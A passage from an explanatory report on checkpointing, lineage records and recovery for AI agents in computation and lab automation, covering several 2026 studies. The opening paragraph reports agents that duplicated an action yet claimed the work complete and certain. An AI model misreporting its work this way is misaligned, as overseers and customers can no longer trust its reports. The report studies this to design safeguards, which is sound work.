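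Customers may also have to discover the mistake themselves. When an agent duplicated an action in Li's main experiment, it reported the work as completed in 90 percent of those tasks. In 80 percent of them, it also listed nothing as uncertain. Because the shop can't rely on such reports, a separate program should compare the payment service's records with the shop's orders every day to find double charges before customers do. The shop's compensation budget should cover the customer's overdraft fee as well as the missing money.

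## Scientific workflows: checkpoints and lineage records

Research agents run simulations, analyse data and operate laboratory instruments. A program can save a simulation's state to a file and restore it later, but nobody can restore a sample that an instrument has burned away. A wrong number in an early analysis can also spread into many later analyses before anyone notices.

### How often to save a long computation

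If a simulation runs for days on thousands of processors, a hardware failure will probably interrupt it. The program saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and resumes from the latest one after a failure. DeltaBox can save a sandbox in milliseconds, but a large simulation may need several minutes to save a checkpoint, during which it does no useful work. Saving less often reduces this lost time but means repeating more work after each failure.

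*Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) derives the best interval in a few lines. Let *C* be the time to save a checkpoint, *M* the mean time between failures and *W* the interval between checkpoints. The program spends *C* out of every *W* on saving. On average a failure strikes halfway through an interval, so it destroys *W*/2 of work, and this happens once every *M*. The wasted share of the time is

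waste = *C*/*W* + *W*/(2*M*)

At the minimum, the slope of this curve is zero:

−*C*/*W*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so *W* = √(2*CM*)

Engineers call this the Young-Daly interval. Young published the formula in 1974, and Daly later refined it to include the recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains.

Suppose a checkpoint takes 5 minutes and the system fails once every 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. Then *W* = √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes, and the program wastes about 8 percent of its time.

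| Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16.7% | 1.0% | 17.7% |
| 1 hour | 8.3% | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| 2 hours | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 4 hours | 2.1% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| 8 hours | 1.0% | 16.7% | 17.7% |

The least time is wasted when the time spent writing checkpoints equals the time spent redoing lost work. Doubling or halving that interval adds only about 2 percentage points to the waste, so a rough estimate of the failure rate is good enough. Restarting after a failure also takes time, but the same amount whatever the interval. A 15-minute restart once a day adds about 1 percentage point.

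The formula is an approximation that works when saving and restarting take far less time than the system usually runs between failures, a condition that is getting harder to meet. According to *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026), the largest scientific jobs now run for only hours between failures, although laboratories often schedule them for 24 hours. If the system in the example failed every four hours, the best interval would be 49 minutes and the waste about 20 percent. In clusters with over 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), restarting can waste more time than the lost work, and *SPARe* (2026) uses a different formula for that case.

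*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares the formula with records from training a language model on 504 GPUs. In one phase, a checkpoint took 18 seconds to save, and failures came every 56.2 hours on average. The formula gives an interval of 45 minutes, but the operators saved every 2.2 hours. According to the formula, the longer interval increased the share of time wasted only from 1.3 percent to 2.2 percent.

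Across 23 interrupted runs, the mean loss was 0.98 hours, close to the half interval that the formula assumes, but individual losses varied widely. When operators stopped a run themselves, they often did so just after a checkpoint and lost a few minutes of work, while unexpected failures wiped out two to three hours.

### Why the newest checkpoint may be bad

A crash stops the program at once, so the latest checkpoint is normally sound. A silent error, such as a flipped bit in memory, changes the data while the program keeps running. Suppose the program saves checkpoints at 12:00, 14:00 and 16:00. An error occurs at 15:50, and a check detects it at 16:30. The 16:00 checkpoint contains the error, so the program has to return to the 14:00 checkpoint.

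*Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) points out that two checkpoints are enough if errors are always detected within one checkpoint interval. The detection delay is often unknown, however, and *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) notes that it is then often impossible to tell which checkpoint, if any, is valid. The system in *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) handles this by trial and error. It keeps a chain of checkpoints, restores the latest, and goes back one further if the same error reappears.

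Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculate how long that chain should be. If detection takes a time *d* on average, with an exponential distribution, and the program keeps the last *k* checkpoints, the chance that an error has spoiled all of them is at most

*e*^(−(*k* − 1)*W*/*d*)

With checkpoints every two hours and a mean detection time of four hours, this limit is 61 percent for two checkpoints, 14 percent for five and about 1 percent for ten. If all the checkpoints are bad, the program has to restart from the beginning. When storage is limited, a longer interval lets the same number of checkpoints cover a longer period. Keeping a few old checkpoints at wider spacing, as Railway does with its weekly and monthly snapshots, has a similar effect.

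Slow error detection does not change the checkpoint interval that wastes the least time, provided the program keeps enough checkpoints. Aupy and colleagues proved this while correcting an earlier formula. The delay adds the same amount of lost time to every error, much as a slow restart does.

A program can also check its data just before saving, so it never stores a bad checkpoint. If the check fails, the program repeats the whole interval instead of half of it on average, so the 2 disappears from the formula. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) applies this version to AI agents, counting steps instead of minutes. If each step has a chance *ε* of going wrong, and checking and saving together take as long as *c* steps, the best interval is roughly √(*c*/*ε*) steps. For an agent that errs once in 100 steps, with checking and saving taking as long as four steps, the best interval is about 20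 steps. The task then takes around 45 percent longer than it would with no errors and no checks.

That calculation assumes that the check catches every error, which the checks available for an agent's work are unlikely to do. An agent that analyses data with last year's calibration also makes a silent error, but a checksum would pass because every bit in memory is correct. If a researcher found the mistake weeks later, restoring a checkpoint from before it would discard weeks of work, much of which never used the old calibration.

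### Lineage as a graph

A lineage record makes it possible to find the affected part. The most widely used format is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three core classes, which Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, summarise:

- **Entity:** a piece of data, such as a file of readings.
- **Activity:** a process that uses entities and generates new ones, such as a conversion.
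- **Agent:** the person or software responsible for an activity.

An AI agent and the researcher who approved its plan are both agents in PROV. Named links connect the three classes. For example, an activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. The links form a graph that a program can follow from a result back to its sources, or from a source forward to everything derived from it.

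*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) contains the record of one task from a chemistry workflow on the Frontier supercomputer. The task took about 0.06 seconds to calculate the energy needed to break a bond between carbon and hydrogen. The record describes what ran, including the input energies, the two fragments left by the break, the result, the start and end times, the machine's name, the processor load and a status of "finished". Other records describe what someone planned to run, and these are a poor basis for tracing a mistake when an agent changes its plan along the way.

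### Recomputing only what depended on the mistake

Suppose an agent studies how rainfall affects nitrate in rivers. Its analysis has ten steps, and at step 3 it converts sensor readings into nitrate levels using last year's calibration file.

| Step | Uses | Minutes | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the sensor readings | Sensor files | 20 | No |
| 2. Remove the background signal | Step 1 | 240 | No |
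| 3. Convert readings to nitrate levels | Step 2, calibration file | 10 | Yes |
| 4. Load the map of sites | Map files | 5 | No |
| 5. Load the rainfall records | Weather files | 60 | No |
| 6. Match nitrate levels to sites | Steps 3 and 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 7. Average by site and day | Step 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 8. Estimate rainfall at each site | Steps 4 and 5 | 180 | No |
| 9. Fit nitrate against rainfall | Steps 7 and 8 | 30 | Yes |
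| 10. Draw the figures | Step 9 | 5 | Yes |

When someone discovers the mistake, a program can search the lineage graph:

1. It marks the output of step 3 as wrong.
2. It finds every activity that used a marked entity, and marks what that activity generated.
3. It repeats this until it finds nothing new.

The search marks the outputs of steps 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Repeating those five steps with the right calibration takes one hour. Restoring a checkpoint from the end of step 2 and running everything after it would take just over five hours, because it would repeat the rainfall estimates too.

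Researchers rarely have to run this search by hand. Workflow systems such as Snakemake and Nextflow know which step needs which files, and they can store each result for later use. A common method is to calculate a key for every step:

*key* = hash(program, settings, input data)

Before running a step, the system looks for a stored result with the same key. The new calibration file changes the key of step 3, so step 3 runs again. Its new output changes the key of step 6, and so on down the chain. The key of step 8 is the same as before, so the system reuses the rainfall estimates. If a repeated step produces identical output, the keys after it stay the same and the recomputation stops there.

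Reuse goes wrong when a step depends on something that the key leaves out, such as the latest river levels from a website or a program that someone has since updated. The system finds a matching key and returns an outdated result without warning. By default, Nextflow identifies an input file by its path, size and modification time, which is much faster than reading the contents but less reliable. If there is any doubt about a step, repeating it is safer, since an unnecessary run wastes only computing time.

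The same dependencies can limit the damage from a crash. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) uses them to decide which tasks to roll back when a machine fails. It also questions whether the Young-Daly formula applies to these runtimes. The formula assumes that every checkpoint takes equally long and that the whole program returns to the last one, and neither is true of such systems.

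### Decisions as hidden links

The search above could have missed a step that depended on the wrong nitrate levels through the agent's context rather than through a file. Suppose the agent looked at those levels before step 8, saw a peak a week after each storm, and therefore decided to add up rainfall over seven days. The table lists only the map and the rainfall records as inputs to step 8, but the step may also need repeating because the choice of seven days came from the wrong nitrate levels.

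PROV-AGENT extends PROV to cover such connections. It records each tool call as an activity and links it to the model calls that informed it. It links each model call to its prompt, its response and a description of the model that includes its name, provider and settings. It also records the agent's decision as an ordinary entity. In the river study, the graph would run from the nitrate levels to the prompt that contained them, then to the response, the decision and step 8, so the search would mark step 8 as well.

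To collect these records, a developer adds one line above the code of each tool and sends the model calls through a wrapper. The software then records the inputs and outputs as the tools run. The first version describes the agent only by its name and identifier, although the format can also store the versions of the model and the tools.

Souza and colleagues built it for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer adds each layer, sensors measure it, and a physics simulation predicts how different control settings would affect later layers. An analysis program scores the options, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each decision becomes part of the context for the next, over up to several thousand layers, so one bad choice can influence everything printed above it. An engineer can query the lineage graph to see which later decisions a given response affected.

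The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Tracing an error back to layer 40 can show an engineer where to start looking for defects and which prompt to change before the next print, but it doesn't repair the faulty metal part.

Alnasir's September 2026 review, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, makes a more general case for recording decisions. Conventional workflows fix the order of steps in advance. When a model chooses the next step, a record that task B followed task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. Alnasir recommends recording at least the model's version, its input, the rule or threshold it applied and the resulting branch. If the model's output is a probability, the record may also need to include its uncertainty.

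Recording the threshold matters for recovery. Suppose a workflow simulates only the chemical compounds that a model scores above 0.8, and someone later finds an error that lowered every score by 0.05. If the scores and the threshold are on record, a program can list the compounds between 0.75 and 0.8 that the workflow should have simulated. A list of completed simulations alone would not identify them.

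Alnasir also describes workflows in which the model keeps learning from the simulations it selects. These need a checkpoint that covers the simulation, the model's weights and training state, the history of selected data and the state of the workflow, all from the same moment. If someone restored Monday's simulation with Tuesday's model, the model would have learned from simulations that no longer exist. Wu and colleagues found similar mismatches in agent frameworks. Alnasir's review synthesizes other people's systems and does not measure how much recovery improves with fuller records.

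### What a lineage record cannot do

A complete record of a model's decision does not make the decision repeatable. Models usually generate text partly at random, small numerical differences between processors can change the output, and a provider may withdraw the model. This complicates the repair of the river study. If the agent chooses three days of rainfall after the calibration is corrected, the new calibration may be the reason, or the agent might have chosen differently even with the old one.

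To deal with this, the researcher can keep the recorded choice of seven days, repeat the calculations and state that the choice came from faulty data. Another option is to ask the model the same question several times with each calibration and check whether the answers differ by more than chance. If the inputs to a decision have not changed, it is better to reuse the recorded decision than to ask again, since any difference in a new answer would be unrelated to the mistake.

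Publication is an external effect, so a lineage record also cannot undo it. The graph can list the figures and tables that used the wrong calibration, which makes a correction faster to write, but a correction or retraction only compensates for the publication. The laboratory's graph normally covers only its own files, so it omits another group's paper that used the published nitrate levels.

### PACE-SIMS: checkpoints as planned pauses

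Laboratory experiments can be irreversible. In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) had an agent run a secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) instrument, which destroys the material it measures. A beam of ions knocks particles off the sample's surface, and the instrument identifies them by mass. As the beam digs deeper, the instrument builds a profile of the material's composition. If a setting is wrong, the data are poor and that spot on the sample is gone.

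The word "checkpoint" therefore has a different meaning in this system. It is a pause written into the plan, and the control program does not continue until the agent has examined the latest data and made one of four decisions:

- **Accept:** continue with the next measurement.
- **Correct:** adjust a setting by a fixed formula, discard the measurement and repeat it elsewhere on the sample.
- **Retry:** repeat the measurement once elsewhere with the same settings, in case the fault was temporary.
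- **Escalate and hold:** stop and wait for a person.

Repeating a measurement requires undamaged material, so the plan reserves spare locations. Each one serves the same purpose as a saved state in a computer, but can be used only once.

The researcher reviews the plan twice before the run, once for its scientific purpose and once for safety. The agent proposes the safety limits, the researcher approves them, and the control program enforces them.

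Ievlev and colleagues tested the system on four thin films of tungsten oxide, each with a buried layer rich in a rare form of oxygen. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, did not know the films' compositions or their order. It made 35 measurements in 8.1 hours, discarding five and repeating them at spare locations.

Three of the five had the wrong sputter time, which is how long the beam digs between readings. The plan required 50 to 60 readings across each oxide film. After tuning on the first film, the agent got 48 on the second, 66 on the third and 45 on the fourth. The formula multiplies the current sputter time by the number of readings and divides by the target. With a target of 55, it would reduce the sputter time by 13 percent for a profile with 48 readings. The agent used the corrected settings for all later measurements, and they needed no further change. A fixed script with a single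 setting would have produced unsuitable data for three of the four films.

The other two discarded measurements came from a fault in the ion gun. The signal dropped during a measurement, so the agent retried at a spare location. On the second attempt, the signal was about 30 percent too weak. The agent concluded that the beam source had a lasting problem and stopped to avoid using up more of the sample. An operator realigned the gun, and the third attempt succeeded. Nobody had to intervene at the instrument for the last 6.7 hours.

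The results agreed well with measurements the researchers had withheld from the agent. The agent ranked the films correctly, and its estimates of how fast the beam cut into each one matched a separate calibration to within about 1 percent.

How much of this needed an AI model is debatable. Ievlev and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software could have made most of the decisions, including the three corrections, and they published a program that reproduces the sequence from the logged data. They argue that diagnosing the ion gun justified using the agent, because no rule covered that case. That is one event in one session on one instrument, and another run of the same model might have judged it differently.

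Pausing after every measurement doesn't suit all experiments. In a study of how atoms spread through a heated material, for example, the time between measurements is part of the experiment, so a pause would spoil it. The checkpoint then has to come after the whole series, which puts more of the sample at risk.

The system also keeps the complete raw data from every measurement. The agent works with small summaries, but anyone can calculate new ones from the raw data later. A mistake in the analysis, such as a wrong calibration, can therefore be corrected even though the sample can't be recovered.

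### Refused requests in a chromatography campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that could choose and submit measurements but could not control the instrument directly. The instrument, a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, separates a mixture and then identifies its components by mass. Chemists had prepared 28 small wells, of which 24 tested six oxidants at four doses each for making an organic dye and four were controls. Each measurement required injecting liquid from one well.

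A researcher first approved the campaign's limits, including the method, the permitted wells and the number of injections, and separately gave the agent permission to act. Software then checked every request. It refused or deferred 12 (2.6 percent) of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main workspace.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's permission | 1 | An unauthorised injection |
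| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for one experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for it |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | An endless loop of requests |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending two injections on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | Exceeding the limit of 20 waiting runs |

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Each included the reason, and the agent adjusted, for instance by asking the researcher to switch on its permission. Later it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

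Most of the refusals prevented confusion and waste, much as an idempotency key prevents a second payment. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit, so the campaign did not test those two checks. Nobody used the emergency stop either. The checks don't assess chemical hazards, so they would allow a dangerous experiment that used an approved method.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the database, bypassing the approval step. The change was legitimate, but it showed that anyone with write access to the database could change the limit without approval.

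The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as probable liquid-transfer failures. It remeasured one of them without success, and there was no duplicate well to use instead because the chemists had run the reaction only once for each condition.

Liu and colleagues also tested the agent's choices without using any liquid, by replacing the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored data for whichever well the agent selected. They ran 23 campaigns with different limits. With eight or more injections, the agent always found the best well, usually at about the seventh attempt. A random order would need 14.5 attempts on average. The test resembles a dry run, but it works only because someone had already measured every well.

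### La Agente Óptima: restarting without repeating experiments

An agent can also waste samples by learning from a false result. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans experiments with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict the most useful next experiment. In one test, the agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met a surface at 65 degrees. A robot mixed the liquids and measured the angle with a camera.

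The agent's program recorded every failure as an angle of 180 degrees. One failure came from a mixture with more ethanol than the robot could prepare. The optimizer then avoided high concentrations, and its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20 percent ethanol. Two more failures came from mixtures near the best results so far, after a lamp behind the droplet had shifted slightly and the camera software could no longer find the droplet's edge. The false values steered the search away from the most promising region.

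When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that failed measurements should be treated as missing data rather than bad outcomes. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from only the 18 valid measurements, so the robot did not have to repeat any experiments. The new program would retry a failed measurement up to twice, then record the failure without giving the optimizer a value. The next five experiments all worked, so this rule was never needed. The best angle improved from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees over the whole session, and the agent concluded that those two liquids probably could not reach 65.

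The agent was right to keep the eight low-ethanol experiments because their angle measurements were sound. The false value had affected only which mixtures the robot tested. In the river study, by contrast, the choice of seven days changed the rainfall figures themselves. A lineage record that includes decisions will mark both sets of results as affected, so someone still has to work out which are actually wrong.

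In a second test, the agent ran a chemical reactor at the University of Amsterdam's flow chemistry platform, RoboChem-Flex, over five days. Several rules governed how a run could start, stop and resume:

- Before the first experiment, the agent wrote out its request as structured text for the operator to inspect, and no hardware moved.
- The robot's own control service accepted only one campaign at a time. It rejected any request that conflicted with its record of the robot's state or with what the equipment could do.
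- A technician on site had to confirm which vial was in which position before any chemistry could begin.
- If a run failed before its analysis, the agent either retried it or paused the campaign so that it could resume later.
- Only runs with a valid analysis counted as results for the optimizer.
- After five results in a row with no product, the program would stop, because a series like that suggests a broken instrument.

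The technician's confirmation covers the physical state of the lab, which no software checkpoint contains. If someone swaps two vials while a campaign is paused, the next experiment uses the wrong chemical even though every saved file is still correct.

The first experiment reported a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant that either the reaction or the measurement had failed. At the operator's request, the agent retrieved the raw spectrum, confirmed that the instrument had run as intended and found no sign of the product, so it kept the result. It excluded three other runs because their analyses were faulty. Over the 23 valid experiments, the best yield rose from 30 percent among the six starting experiments to 58.8 percent.

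### When a robot can repeat a step

Retrying is riskier when the failed step has already changed the sample. If a pipette releases half its liquid and then jams, repeating the full step would leave one and a half times the intended amount in the well. In *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the robot therefore first assesses what a failed step has changed. It retries if the sample and equipment are still in a suitable state. If something is out of place but can be corrected, the robot fixes it before retrying. If the experiment is no longer valid, it stops.

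For example, if a robot fails to tighten the cap on a tube and the tube is still in position, the robot can try again. If the tube has tilted, another attempt would also fail, so the robot straightens it first.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks involving cell culture plates, one with 20 operations and the other with 31. Across 50 runs of each task, recovery raised the success rate from 54 to 66 percent on the shorter task and from 40 to 58 percent on the longer one. They also measured how much each kind of recovery contributed, in a separate comparison with 40 runs per setting.

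| Recovery method | Shorter task | Longer task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Retry only | 22 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Retry, or restore the conditions first | 26 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

Even with both methods, 33 of the 80 runs failed. Alignment or contact problems caused 16 of these failures, and the state of the liquid caused nine.

A laboratory needs lineage records for its equipment as well as its data to find out which samples a faulty step affected. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan et al., 2026) describes a system that gives each run an identifier linking its protocol, samples, device commands and measurements. Each command does one thing, such as dispensing a stated volume, and the system logs the device's response. If a researcher discovers that a pump has been dispensing too little since Tuesday, they can look up every sample it has filled since then. The agent can choose among the commands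 but cannot rewrite the code that controls a device while an experiment is running, so a logged command means the same thing throughout the run.
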